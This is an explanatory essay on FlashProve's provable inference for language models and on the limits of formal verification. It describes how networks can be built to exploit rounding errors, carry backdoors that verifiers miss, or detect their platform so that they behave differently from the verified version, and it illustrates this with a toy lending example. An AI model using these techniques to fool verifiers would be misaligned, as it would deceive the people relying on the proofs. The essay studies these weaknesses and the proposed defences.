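The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta language model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the system proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor running 24 threads, or 21 seconds on one thread. Committing to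 the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

At 110 tokens per second, a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds, but that speed depends on proving 24 requests together. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on an unrelated system with a similar name, cites 58.8 seconds for a single request. That is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

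The average processor time was about 72 times that of running the model with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and 94 times at the heaviest load. But Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that the comparison is with prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt. Models read many prompt tokens at once but write their replies one token at a time, which usually takes more processor time per token. The ratio would probably be smaller if the comparison were with writing a long reply.

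By default, the proof establishes only that one token is the model's first choice after the text before it. A cheaper model could have written that earlier text, and might often choose the same next token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to speed in the developers' tests, so customers should ask for this fuller check. They also need to get the fingerprint from someone they trust, such as the auditor who evaluated the model, because a dishonest provider could publish the cheaper model's fingerprint instead.

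A more serious limitation is that FlashProve proves the output of an integer version of the model. Companies normally run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. Solberg explains that the results can change with the software, the number of requests processed together and the order of additions. He reports that the integer version's top prediction differed from that of the ordinary 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another.

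Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 attempts if the differences were independent. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's first choice at every position. A provider that served the right model with such software could therefore fail the strict check. It would have to serve the integer version or use a looser check that accepts some deviations and doesn't establish how the text was generated.

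Song objects that FlashProve therefore proves a surrogate rather than the model that companies run. This is a fair criticism of using it with existing services, but a company could choose to serve the surrogate. Customers' willingness to accept that would depend on the surrogate's quality. Solberg's system also uses integer models, and two of them scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He says FlashProve's developers published no such comparison.

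### Three versions of one system

FlashProve comes with a fast checker in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The developers used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge in the cryptographic sense. Completeness means that an honest provider's proof will be accepted. Soundness means that a dishonest provider has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

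The developers acknowledge that these guarantees may not apply to the program people run. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and that the team does not promise that all three match. The two checkers agreed on every test proof, but an attacker would look for a proof the team had not tested. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it could not make a correct checker accept a false statement, but it could reveal information about the weights. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to generate a proof might leak such information, a risk this version doesn't address.

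Someone has to read the formal statements and decide whether they express what the developers intended. Infobae reports that the FlashProve team, which had Claude's help in optimising the system, included statements for people to audit for this reason. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal, who also co-authored FlashProve, describes similar work on another cryptographic system. Dalal found strong evidence that the theorems followed from their assumptions, but did not consider this a substitute for peer review. Both the assumptions and the software that checks the proofs could still be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, mentions that Lean itself has had a soundness bug.

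### How rounding can break a proof

Formal verifiers face a similar gap, because their proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and deployed programs round. A modified toy network shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone adds a penalty to the lender's score:

new score = y − 4·ReLU(0.5 − s), where s = x1 + 1000 − 1000

In exact arithmetic, s equals the applicant's income. For incomes between 0.8 and 1.0 and debts between 0.1 and 0.3, the penalty is zero and the score is at least 1.1, as before. A verifier can prove that the network approves everyone in this set.

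Now suppose the lender's computer keeps only three significant digits. When it adds 1,000 to an income of 0.9, it rounds the sum from 1,000.9 to 1,000. Subtracting 1,000 leaves zero, so the penalty becomes 2.

| Calculation for the applicant at (0.9, 0.2) | s | Penalty | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 0.9 | 0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Three digits, (0.9 + 1000) − 1000 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | No |
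| Three digits, 0.9 + (1000 − 1000) | 0.9 | 0 | 1.5 | Yes |

The program in the second row refuses every applicant in the set, even though the proof is correct for exact arithmetic. Real computers keep more digits, but replacing 1,000 with 100 million has the same effect in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits.

Jia and Rinard demonstrated such failures on trained networks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). A complete verifier had certified that small changes to certain images could not alter a classifier's answer. They searched for inputs close to the edge of what the verifier would certify, where a tiny rounding error could change the result, and found images on which the running classifier violated the verified property. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

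Zombori and colleagues showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) that an attacker could exploit rounding in the verifier. They designed networks whose true robustness was very different from what a leading verifier calculated. They also took an existing network and added a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's behaviour when a trigger appears in the input, and the verifier missed it completely. The simplest version of the construction is easy to spot from its unusual weights, but they found ways to make it less conspicuous.

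A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the bounds always contain the exact result. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness, and distinguish it from practical soundness, which requires the bounds to contain whatever the deployed program outputs. In the modified toy network, a verifier that subtracts 1,000 from 1,000 first would calculate that s lies between 0.8 and 1.0. These bounds are correct for exact arithmetic, but a program that adds in the other order gets zero.

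To test this distinction, Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its additions, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The experiments show that a proof about exact arithmetic is not enough when the person who supplied the network may be dishonest. They don't show how often ordinary networks fail this way, because these networks were built to do so.

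### Proposed repairs

Zombori and colleagues suggested slightly changing the network's weights before verifying it. Their attack depends on large numbers cancelling almost exactly, and a small change can prevent this. If the subtracted number in the example became 1,001, s would be at most zero, and the verifier would detect that the property was false even in exact arithmetic. But if it became 999, the penalty would stay at zero and the verifier would detect nothing. Zombori and colleagues offered the defence only against their particular attack and expected that other attacks were possible.

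A more general approach is to include rounding in the proof. Jia and Rinard argue that a reliable verifier must model every rounding error accurately or assume the worst. For example, if the lender could prove that rounding never changes a score by more than 0.2, a proof that the exact score exceeds 0.7 would guarantee that the computed score exceeds 0.5. But that limit must cover every order in which the deployed software might add the numbers, and even ten numbers can be ordered in more than three million ways. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve than theoretical soundness.

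Another solution is to make the running program match the mathematics. One advantage of the integer models in FlashProve and Sable is that integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided the numbers stay within the computer's range. The proof system still has to handle large numbers correctly, because Sable's numbers wrap around at a prime of about 2.1 billion. If they wrapped around at 7, 3 + 5 would equal 1, so a dishonest provider could pass off 1 as the sum. Solberg prevents this by proving limits on every quantity so that none can wrap around.

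Song proposes keeping the ordinary floating-point model and proving that each operation in a random sample is accurate to within a specified rounding error. His tests on 3.81 million blocks and rows of calculations produced no false alarms. However, the default settings accept a reply even if just under half the computation is wrong, and generating a proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Song published the work as an independent researcher, and parts of the security argument are still unproved.

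### No formula for "harmless"

Even if a proof applied exactly to the running program, it would cover only the property that somebody wrote down. FlashProve's property is easy to specify, because "these weights produced this token" refers only to a calculation. Nobody has a comparable formal statement of "this model is honest" or "this reply is harmless". Such a statement would have to account for what the reader already knows, what they intend to do and what happens afterwards. For example, a correct list of household chemicals that react dangerously could prevent an accident or help somebody cause one.

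FlashProve would verify a dangerous model's replies as readily as a safe one's. Testing the model before recording its fingerprint would help, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is possible to plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and 14 others, sets out an ambitious response to the specification problem. It proposes combining a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

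For a lender, the world model might predict how borrowers' incomes change, and the specification might require that no more than 1 per cent of them end up with debts they cannot repay. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems need quantitative guarantees, which testing alone cannot provide. Their approach would also let people inspect the assumptions behind a guarantee. A regulator who thought the lender had underestimated the risk of a recession could challenge that part of the world model without having to understand the neural network. But if the model did underestimate the risk, more than 1 per cent of borrowers could end up with debts they cannot repay, even though the proof was valid.

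Andrew Dickson criticised this programme, along with related proposals for provably safe AI, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can at best guarantee properties of rough approximations of the physical world. In his view, the threats that worry people most are too complex to model, and nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects in a human body. Dickson also argues that proofs about physical systems are harder to check than proofs about software, because someone has to inspect the system to see whether it matches the description.

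He expected AI to help little with these problems until it was too late. Since then, AI has become much better at writing formal proofs. Xena notes that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 and that about 45 per cent came with Lean code, although nobody had systematically run the tests that AI-generated code needs. This progress makes the verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme more realistic. It does less to answer Dickson's main objection, which concerns the world model, because biologists cannot define their subject exactly, as mathematicians can.

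Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that the approach can give useful guarantees in particular domains without a complete model of the world. Engineers already work this way when they design a bridge for the heaviest load it might carry, without predicting every vehicle that will cross it.

This reply is convincing when a simple limit covers most of the danger. A lender could prove that no loan will require repayments of more than a third of the applicant's stated income, with little need for a world model. A similar limit is harder to identify for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, because the harm depends on what people do with the answers.
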